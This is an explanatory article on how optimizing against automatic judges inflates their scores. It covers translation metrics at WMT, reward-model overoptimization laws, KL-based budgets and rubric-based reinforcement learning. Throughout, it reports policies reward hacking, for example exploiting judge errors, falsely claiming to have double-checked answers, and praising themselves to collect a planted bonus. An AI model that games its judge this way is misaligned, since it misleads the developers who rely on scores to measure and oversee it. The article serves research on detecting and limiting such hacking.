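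chrF isn't the truth, so the researchers also compared COMET with scores from human raters. They used the 2024 results of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where Tower-v2-70B had competed with COMET-based MBR. They measured its lead over four systems that had not used COMET, and did the same for GPT-4, the best system according to the raters. COMET overstated Tower's leads relative to the human scores, much as it had relative to chrF. This is stronger evidence than a disagreement between metrics, but GPT-4 and Tower are different models, and COMET might favour Tower's style even without MBR. A version of Tower without COMET selection, scored by the same raters, would have made a cleaner comparison.

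### A correction from unaffected metrics

Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction, MINTADJUST, that needs no human labels. It replaces the inflated COMET score with a prediction of what COMET would normally be, given the other metrics:

1. Collect translations from a system that did not use COMET to select its output.
2. Score them with COMET and with several other metrics.
3. Train a model to predict the COMET score from the others. The researchers used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
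4. For each translation under evaluation, report the predicted COMET score instead of the actual one.

If selecting with COMET has raised the COMET score but not the other metrics, the prediction based on those metrics leaves out that rise. It would also leave out a real improvement that only COMET could detect. The other metrics are partly affected too, because selecting with COMET also inflates the learned metrics that resemble it.

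The test of MINTADJUST covered 11 language pairs from WMT24 and used every comparison between Tower with MBR and another system. The measure was soft pairwise accuracy, which is 1 if a metric agrees with the human raters on both which system is better and how certain the difference is.

| Method | All comparisons | Comparisons with top systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
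| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET, which made the selection | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MINTADJUST comes first in both columns, but its lead over uncorrected COMET is 0.0001 in one and 0.0071 in the other. Its advantage is somewhat more consistent across language pairs than these averages suggest. A version that learned from all the other systems and used only reference-based metrics reached 0.8656. The researchers found it by trying several versions on the same test data, so it might score lower on new data.

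The uncorrected scores are more surprising because COMET, the one metric developers would normally be told not to use here, did slightly better than either xCOMET or MetricX. chrF is less closely related to COMET, but it was far less accurate. Switching to another metric can therefore mean choosing between a judge that shares the original's bias and one that is too inaccurate to be useful. Human labels avoid that choice, but they cost more.

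### What human raters found at WMT25

WMT runs a yearly competition in which teams translate the same unseen texts. In 2025 the organizers evaluated 60 systems, of which teams submitted 36 and the organizers added 24, mostly general language models. They published an automatic ranking in August and a human one in November. Some teams had trained their systems on the metrics behind the automatic ranking and others had not, so the two rankings offer a natural experiment.

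The automatic ranking, AutoRank, combined five scores with equal weight. Three came from the trained metrics MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi. The other two came from the language models GPT-4.1 and Command A, which graded translations with a prompt called GEMBA. The best system has an AutoRank of 1. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that some teams had optimized their systems for these metrics. The organizers had included GEMBA partly to reduce the bias towards such systems, but some teams had used GEMBA as a reward too.

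*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the human ranking for 16 language pairs. Annotators marked the errors in each translation and gave it a score from 0 to 100, though two language pairs used a scale on which errors count as negative points.

The clearest case is Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent. *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, by Zheng, Li and colleagues, reports that the model learned first from translations by several stronger models and then by reinforcement learning. According to the organizers, the reward came from a larger version of xCOMET and from GEMBA run on a different language model, DeepSeek V3. The training judges were therefore very similar to AutoRank's, but not identical.

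AutoRank put Shy first in 15 of the 16 pairs. The human raters put it in the top group in only three of those 15: English to Italian, English to Korean and Czech to Ukrainian. This table shows seven of the 15 pairs. A range means the raters' scores could not separate Shy from its neighbours. The human reference counts as one of the competitors.

| Language pair | Shy's human rank | Shy's human score | Best machine score |
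|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English–Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| English–Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| English–Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English–Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| English–Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

In English to Czech, Shy ranked first on all three trained metrics. It scored 0.639 on xCOMET, compared with 0.574 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the human raters ranked first. Shy ranked third with both language-model judges, behind Gemini and GPT-4.1.

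AutoRank correctly indicated that Shy was strong for its size, but it wrongly ranked Shy as the best system overall. In Czech, raters scored Shy above the human reference and above DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Among systems with open weights and at most 20 billion parameters, Shy was the best in 10 language pairs.

In the same language pair, the error was much larger for Laniqo, a system that used quality metrics to choose its output. It had the second-highest xCOMET score, at 0.608, but human raters placed it between 17th and 19th out of 20. The two language-model judges also gave it low scores, which lowered its AutoRank position to 14th, so combining different kinds of judge reduced the error in this case.

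### Other explanations for the gap

Differences in the judges used for training can't fully explain these rankings. The systems also differed in size, training data and base model, and no version of Shy without reinforcement learning took part.

Egyptian Arabic shows how misleading the raw gap can be. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and annotators had instructions to give 0 to a translation in the wrong language. Metrics that don't check the target language would probably miss this mistake even in a system that hadn't trained on them. Shy's score of 3.2 therefore mostly reflects a weakness the metrics already had. Training may have made the problem worse, since a reward that ignores dialect doesn't push a policy toward the right one.

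For Maasai, the organizers replaced all five judges with a version of chrF because they didn't trust the learned metrics in that language. Shy again came first, but the raters placed it sixth with a score of 4.8. The judges known to have been used in its training don't explain that result.

The human scores are also noisy. Scores from annotators who rated the same Japanese translations correlated at only 0.28, and the organizers list just one annotator for English to Czech. In a small re-annotation of the Serbian translations, a researcher scored Shy above GPT-4.1, while the official scores for the same documents put GPT-4.1 higher. The general pattern across 15 language pairs is more reliable than Shy's exact rank in any one of them.

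### Inflated gains that were still real

The WMT25 data allow a better comparison because Command A took part both as an ordinary model and as CommandA-WMT, a version adapted for the competition. Its developers trained CommandA-WMT on preferences between translations, had it reason step by step, and selected its output from 20 candidates using MBR with MetricX. Kocmi and colleagues give human scores for both versions in eight language pairs. The table leaves out Maasai, where both scored below 2.

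| Language pair | AutoRank (lower is better), before → after | Human score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 82.6 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 → 1.3 | 86.4 → 88.7 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 → 3.9 | 84.0 → 86.3 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 → 2.6 | 73.2 → 75.5 |
| English–Korean | 6.0 → 2.9 | −4.7 → −4.3 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 → 2.1 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 → 4.1 | 74.0 → 34.6 |

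AutoRank improved in all seven rows. Human scores rose in five, although the differences in Italian and Korean are too small to separate the two versions. In Czech to German, raters found the adapted version slightly but measurably worse. In Egyptian Arabic, its human score fell by more than half, probably because it wrote more standard Arabic. The adaptation changed several things at once, so the table can't isolate the effect of MBR. It does show that a metric-optimized system can be better than the original, and that AutoRank improved by about the same amount whether human scores rose substantially, showed no clear gain or fell sharply.

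Google's entry, GemTrans, is a version of Gemma 3 that was fine-tuned and then trained by reinforcement learning with translation metrics as rewards. GemTrans had a better AutoRank score than the original 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in all five language pairs where people rated both. Human raters saw a clear improvement only in Estonian, from 45.9 to 51.7. In English to Czech, the AutoRank score improved from 9.2 to 5.1 while the human score fell from 75.6 to 73.2, a drop within the noise.

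Earlier research also suggests that optimizing for a metric can help. Pombal and colleagues cite four studies from 2022 and 2023 in which human raters preferred translations selected with quality metrics to those from ordinary decoding. One of these, by Fernandes and colleagues, also warned against evaluating MBR with the metric used for selection. As in the earlier best-of-n example, selection can improve the output and still raise the score by more than the improvement justifies.

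Training on a metric can also produce gains that people confirm. A paper on Direct Quality Optimization, in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, used a learned metric that needs no reference translation as a stand-in for human preferences, and human evaluation confirmed the improvement. The model also got better in languages that this training had not covered, which would be surprising if it had only learned the metric's quirks. But training on a learned metric does not guarantee such gains. In a 2023 study by Yan and colleagues, models optimized for BLEURT could produce absurd translations with high scores.

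In 2025, AutoRank also helped determine which systems the human raters saw, so a system that people would have liked but that scored poorly on the metrics might never have reached them. For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) announced that people would evaluate every submission except obviously broken ones, and that the organizers would no longer publish a preliminary automatic ranking.

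## How much optimization a reward model's score survives

In the translation experiments, picking one of 20 candidates was enough to raise a metric's score while other metrics fell. To find the point at which further optimization does harm, researchers need true verdicts on an enormous number of outputs, and human raters cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the raters with a model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*:

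1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters serves as the reference judge, and whatever it prefers counts as the truth.
2. The policy writes pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the reference judge labels the better one. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of them set aside for validation.
3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from these labels and serve as training judges.
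4. The researchers optimize a policy against one training judge, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and score the outputs with both judges.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the reference judge is much larger than the reward model to imitate real training, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. The simulation leaves out the further problem that human labels may not match what people really want.

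One of the test questions was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A training judge with 12 million parameters chose these answers:

| n | Answer kept | Training judge's score | Reference judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With more samples to choose from, the training judge picked a wrong answer, the pothole, which it scored much higher than the right one, the sponge. The reference judge also scored the pothole higher, so it is an imperfect standard of correctness. The pattern is much smoother when averaged over many questions.

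### Measuring how far a policy has moved

KL divergence measures how different the optimized policy's outputs are from the starting policy's. Each output has a ratio, which is its probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of this ratio over the optimized policy's outputs, measured in nats. It is 0 if nothing has changed, and log 2, or about 0.69, if every output the optimized policy writes is twice as likely as under the starting policy.

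For best-of-n, the value follows from n alone. Let u be the share of the starting policy's outputs that score below a given output. That output wins if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n samples could be the winner. Selection therefore makes the output n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, and the logarithm of this ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. Over the winning outputs, log u averages −1/n, so

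KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.7726 − 0.9375 ≈ 1.84 nats. It is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the KL divergence. It is accurate if the model is very unlikely to write the same output twice among the n samples and no two outputs get the same score. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the true KL divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats for any n. Similarly, the accept-or-reject judge in the earlier best-of-n table accepts 52.5% of outputs, so selection can't move the policy by more than log(1/0.525), or 0.64 nats.

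### Where true quality peaks

Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's true quality to 0 and wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence. The reference judge's average score, R, then followed two simple curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. Both depend on the training judge. The formulas are unproven fits to data, but the one for best-of-n was chosen using runs up to n = 1,000 and then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

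True quality peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β times the distance. The gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

The training judge's score has no peak. With best-of-n it can't have one, because adding samples never lowers the expected maximum. In the experiments, the score eventually rose roughly in proportion to d under both methods, and kept rising after true quality started to fall. The table below illustrates this with invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25, and a judge's score equal to d.

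| n | KL (nats) | Training judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Light optimization looks good here, since best-of-16 gets 90% of the available gain. But someone who saw only the judge's scores would have no reason to stop at 16, or at 147.

This fall in quality requires error drift, meaning that the judge's errors get worse on the outputs that optimization favours. Gao and colleagues give the example of a judge trained on data in which longer answers are always better. Such a judge keeps rewarding length even when longer answers are no longer better. Ordinary noise wouldn't produce the fall. If the judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, half of any rise in the score reflects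 better quality, so quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly.

The same rise and fall occurs outside the simulation. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found it when best-of-n selected answers to school mathematics problems, with accuracy measured against an answer key.

### Judge size, policy size and KL penalties

Larger training judges gave higher and later peaks. The coefficients changed smoothly with the number of parameters, so the peak for a judge of a given size could be predicted. More training data also helped, although judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

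Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. But the reference score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between the training judge's score and the reference score was also almost the same. This held with judges of 12 million and 3 billion parameters.

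That is mildly encouraging for policies that catch up with their judge, since it suggests that the judge's quality sets the limit. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers tried only two policy sizes, both from the GPT-3 series, and they warn that their laws may break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating a judge.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods such as direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference data without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4 as the reference judge. Quality again rose and then fell, and with loose KL limits it was often best after only a quarter of the training data. Smaller policies did worse. A model with 1 billion parameters overoptimized almost immediately, while one with 6.9 billion was less prone to it.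 This doesn't really contradict the earlier result, because in these methods the policy's own probabilities act as the judge, so a smaller policy also means a weaker judge.

In the simulation by Gao and colleagues, a policy's true quality depended only on how far it had moved from its starting point, with or without a KL penalty. The penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending training early would have. At any given distance, it also raised the training judge's score without raising true quality, which made that score slightly more misleading. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

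### How the budget grows with the judge's data

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that the achievable gain in true quality grows as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons the judge was trained on and K is the KL budget. The theorem addresses how far a policy can safely move for a given M, which the 2023 laws don't cover.

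Their model has a large collection of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of them relevant. The policy can use the comparisons in any way it likes, but its gain can't exceed

σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof bounds the gain in two ways, and the smaller bound applies.

- **The KL budget.** The starting policy chooses without any information about rewards, so the reward of its choice has the same bell-shaped distribution as the collection. High rewards in such a distribution are rare, and making rare outputs common costs KL. For any positive t, a budget of K allows a gain of at most K/t + tσ²/2. The best choice of t turns this into σ√(2K).
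- **The data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is just the average. The policy therefore can't do better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws, and the expected maximum of N such draws grows only as σ√(2 log N).

To show how close a policy can get to the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair to get their full ranking. A policy that picks the top response from a random subset, whose size is set by K, comes within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when both budgets are large.

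The policy's KL budget should therefore grow as log(pM). Doubling the data adds 0.69 nats to the budget, and multiplying the data by ten adds 2.3. For best-of-n, KL grows as log n, so twice the data allows about twice as many samples. The return is still small, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference judge and trained judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its labels. Each judge selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each judge, they found the n with the highest reference score, then checked how that peak grew with M. For the smallest judge, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation between ten versions trained on different amounts of data, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

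Plain log M did almost as well as √log M, at 99.0%, and very slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the results for this judge don't determine the exact formula. They show that the returns to data diminish very quickly. Results for the larger judges favoured √log M somewhat more clearly. The tests didn't involve human labels or training a policy.

The theorem gives a ceiling but doesn't predict a fall beyond it. In the construction that reaches the ceiling, the judge scores each response at its expected true reward given the data. Selecting on such a score past the limit wastes effort but does no damage, and the score is right on average even for the selected outputs. Real reward models are not calibrated this way. The rule also leaves out a constant, and p is a stylized quantity that nobody can measure from a dataset. A developer can use the rule to decide how much to extend a budget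 that has already worked, but not to set the first one.

### Good average agreement and bad choices

Developers usually check a judge by measuring how closely its scores match trusted labels across a whole dataset. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this check can be a poor guide to how the scores hold up under optimization. In the study, GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. Across all responses, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data. Using GPT-5's scores to choose one response per prompt captured only 21% of the gain that perfect choices would have made over random ones. GPT-5 picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

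Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get better responses than others from every model, and a judge can detect that even if it can't tell which response to a given prompt is better. The correlation within prompts was only 0.27. The judge also gave only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the comparisons were ties. If four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, the expected quality of the chosen response is 0.74.

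Five other judges, tested on 500 of the prompts, showed the same gap:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The candidates in these tests mostly came from different models or system prompts. Best-of-n normally samples one model repeatedly, which should make the choice harder. In a 24-prompt pilot that did this, the overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge captured 2.2% of the possible gain, a figure that is imprecise because the pilot was so small. Asking GPT-5 to compare two responses directly, instead of scoring each separately, raised its share of the gain from 21.1% to 61.2%, but this advantage disappeared in a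 stricter test with four candidates.

Landesberg did not train any models. But reinforcement learning also often compares responses to one prompt, so a judge with this weakness would probably give it a poor signal. Two studies of training are consistent with this. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the two among models of the same size. A high agreement figure is therefore a poor reason to allow more optimization.

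### Whether KL is the right measure

KL divergence works well for comparing runs of a single method but can mislead when used to compare different methods. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same true quality, and also overoptimized more slowly per nat. Some of that KL may come from changes to the policy that affect neither judge's score. A KL budget that is safe for reinforcement learning could be well past the point where true quality peaks for best-of-n.

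A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee small errors either. If a policy changes only by always doing something it used to do with probability q, its divergence from the starting model is log(1/q) nats. Suppose the starting model already used the earlier exploit of claiming to have double-checked the answer one time in five. A policy that always makes the claim has a divergence of only 1.6 nats, less than best-of-16. For an exploit that was originally one in a million, the divergence would be 13.8 nats. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues more generally that distance alone can't rank methods by their vulnerability, because vulnerability depends on where the judge's mistakes are.

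The worst case is a judge with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policies then get an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence and no real improvement. Suppose one output in a million scores 1,000 and the rest average 0. A policy that writes this output 1% of the time scores about 10 on average and has a KL divergence of 0.08 nats, less than half that of best-of-2.

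Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in two open reward models and found little sign of them. The highest-scoring text their search found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by 0.03. They also prove that a KL penalty works if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, but they doubt that real errors are independent. A judge that marks out of ten can't give a score of 1,000, but the double-checking claim can still earn an answer a higher score than it deserves.

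*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses another measure, χ²-divergence, to bound how well a judge's accuracy carries over to a new policy. This is the average ratio of new to old probability, without the logarithm, minus 1. It is about 100 for the one-in-a-million exploit, so it reflects the danger where KL does not. By a standard inequality, the judge's average error on the new outputs is at most √(1 + χ²) times its root-mean-square error on the old ones. For best-of-16, that factor is at most 2.9.

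This is the most rigorous argument for light optimization, but it isn't very useful in practice. The judge in the earlier best-of-n table is wrong about 7.5% of the starting model's outputs. For best-of-16, the inequality guarantees only that the judge's score is at most 79 points too high, while the actual gap is 9.5 points. Using the inequality also requires true labels to measure the judge's error on the starting model's outputs.

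### Finding the budget without outside labels

A training judge's scores can't show where true quality peaks. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a general version of this for any number of judges. Each score is true quality plus an error, so adding an amount to a response's quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. The same scores are therefore consistent with selected responses of higher or lower quality. Disagreement between judges can reveal only the errors they don't share.

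If the judge's errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, best-of-n overstates the score on average by at most √(2 log n) standard deviations of the judge's error, plus any constant bias. This bound grows slowly, from 2.4 standard deviations at n = 16 to 3.7 at n = 1,000. Estimating the standard deviation requires outside labels.

A developer also can't assume that a little optimization is safe. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible patterns as n grows: quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. In the last case, it is best not to optimize at all. The paper's theorem rules out more than one change of direction for any bounded true reward, which seems too strong, because if quality goes up and down several times along the judge's ranking,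 the best-of-n curve can as well. The paper's method for finding the best n, HedgeTune, needs a sample of outputs with both judge scores and true scores.

Soft best-of-n picks at random among the candidates, with better odds for higher scores. Choosing how strongly to favor higher scores still requires labels. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this method on robot control with 75 candidates. The method helped modestly, but no setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of judge error.

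Signals from inside training have a mixed record. *EvalStop* (2026) compared rules for stopping training runs early. A rule based only on the training loss leveling off caught 38.3% of the runs that were exploiting their reward, but it also stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off at a similar point in both. A rule that used outside evaluations stopped 1.5% of healthy runs, and 98.3% of the runs it flagged were exploiting their reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) had more success with an automatic detector of reward hacking. It used the detector to decide when to stop, and the resulting policy beat one trained with a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged that comparison and also identified the hacking, so the evidence for the detector still came from a judge outside the training.

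A developer can find a safe budget by collecting true labels at several strengths of optimization and stopping where quality peaks. Those labels already measure the improvement, so the developer has little reason to report the training judge's score as evidence of it. The developer needs the judge's score only to reuse the budget on a new run without new labels, which assumes the new policy will find the same mistakes in the judge at the same distance.

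## Rubric-based training with a weak judge and a strong judge

A developer can train the policy against a much more capable judge, instead of limiting how far the policy moves, to try to keep the false-positive rate (FPR) low throughout training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this at the data company Scale AI. They trained the same policy against a weak judge and against a strong one, then scored the results with a panel of three other models.

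The reward came from rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and the judge marks each criterion as met or not met. Yang and colleagues reproduce an example from RubricHub, a collection that both projects used. The prompt is a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Several of the 16 criteria cover medical facts, such as that cases peak between the ages of two and three. Others require the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and a numbered list of anatomical factors, while another requires a brief, direct answer.

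Let w be a criterion's weight, and let g be 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. The reward is

R = [Σ w·g (over positive weights) + Σ |w|·(1 − g) (over negative weights)] / Σ |w|

Negative weights are for undesirable features, and a response earns the absolute value of the weight by avoiding the feature. With weights of 5, 3 and −2, a response that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the undesirable feature gets (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. All the weights in the Scale AI experiment were positive, so the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met.

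### Two judges for one policy

Mahmoud and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, as the policy. They trained it on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they ran training once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, and kept everything else the same. GPT-4o-mini is much cheaper to run, which is partly why developers often choose judges like it.

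The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which took part in training. The table compares each judge's verdicts with the panel's majority vote on the untrained policy's responses. The error rates are shares of all verdicts.

| Judge and subject | Agrees with panel | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
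| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

An agreement of 83% is only slightly better than the roughly 75% that a judge would get by rejecting everything, because the untrained policy fails most criteria. The panel gave it a score of about 0.25 in medicine. If a quarter of the criteria are met, GPT-4o-mini accepts 25 − 6.8 + 10.3 = 28.5% of all criteria, and 36% of those acceptances are wrong. The same estimate for GPT-OSS-120B is 18%.

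### How many new credits were wrong

A rising reward means that the judge is crediting criteria it did not credit before. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how many of these new credits were wrong, and called the result the exploitation rate:

1. Every 25 training steps, the policy answers the same 300 test prompts.
2. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but did not at the previous checkpoint.
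3. A new credit is wrong if all three panel members mark the criterion as not met.
4. The exploitation rate is the total weight of the wrong new credits divided by the total weight of all new credits.

If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the exploitation rate is 40%.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medicine, the strong judge's rate was close to the value predicted from its errors on the untrained policy, while the weak judge's rate started near its predicted value and then rose far above it. In science, both judges' rates were higher than predicted this way.

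The exploitation rate differs from the FPR, the share of unmet criteria that the judge accepts. It could rise even with fixed error rates, because fewer of the new credits are correct once real improvement slows. The scores give better evidence of drift in the judge's error rates. In medicine under the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's score peaked at or next to the final checkpoint, whereas with fixed error rates it would have fallen too. The strong judge's score, by contrast, closely tracked the panel's.

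Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written rubrics, using GPT-4.1 as the grader. The untrained policy scored 0.214. Training against the weak judge raised this to 0.293 at step 200, but it had fallen to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy trained against the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. GPT-4o-mini's score therefore correctly indicated that its policy had improved on the starting model, but the score kept rising later in training even though quality did not.

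The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the strong one made about a seventh as many, which gave the policy fewer errors to exploit. A language model classified all 53,447 cases from the four runs in which a judge wrongly credited a response with meeting a requirement. In 36% of them, the judge had accepted part of a requirement as the whole. In 35%, it had credited something the response only implied or left unsupported, and in the rest it had accepted a related claim or topic in place of the right one. These proportions were nearly identical for both judges.

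This analysis treats the panel's verdicts as correct, but the panel consists of three models. Requiring all three to reject a credit makes the exploitation rate a conservative estimate only if they don't make the same mistakes. They may well share some, since Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges are equivalent to only about two independent ones. Both training judges and one panel member also come from OpenAI. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with human experts, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the panel members, so some of the credits it gave and the panel rejected may have been correct. Each result also comes from a single training run. A 26-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller differences between runs could be.

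### What happens as the policy catches up

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies got higher scores from the panel, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. These policies must have been closer in ability to the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, but this had little effect on exploitation. Gao and colleagues had likewise found that overoptimization depended much more on the judge's quality than on the policy's size. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train the larger policies against the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. That experiment would show whether a strong judge's error rates rise as the policy gets closer to it in ability.

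Gupta and Joshi describe a judge, working without reference answers, whose FPR was 32% on a weak model's answers and 83% on a stronger model's. The rate rose without any optimization against the judge, presumably because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot. So a judge's accuracy measured before training can become out of date even if the policy never learns to exploit the judge.

Accuracy thresholds don't carry over well between tasks either. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarize, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. GPT-4o-mini's 76% agreement in science falls in the harmful range, yet the panel's score for the policy it trained rose from 0.30 to 0.35.

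A large gap also doesn't help if the judge has a consistent flaw. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted such flaws, using a policy with 4 billion parameters and a judge with 27 billion. The reward was the judge's ordinary rubric score, from 0 to 1, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second copy of the judge detected a chosen feature. The features were particular words, polite closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. They tested each one on medical questions and on instruction following.

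In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. A check of the self-praise runs at step 400 would have found nothing wrong. Once exploitation began, the total reward kept climbing while the ordinary rubric score stalled or fell. Exploitation tended to start earliest for features that were already common in good answers, because training reinforced them along with the good answers.

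On HealthBench, the untrained policy scored 42.8, and training without a planted flaw raised this to 47.4. The policy that learned to use the favoured words still improved slightly, to 44.4, but the one that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1.

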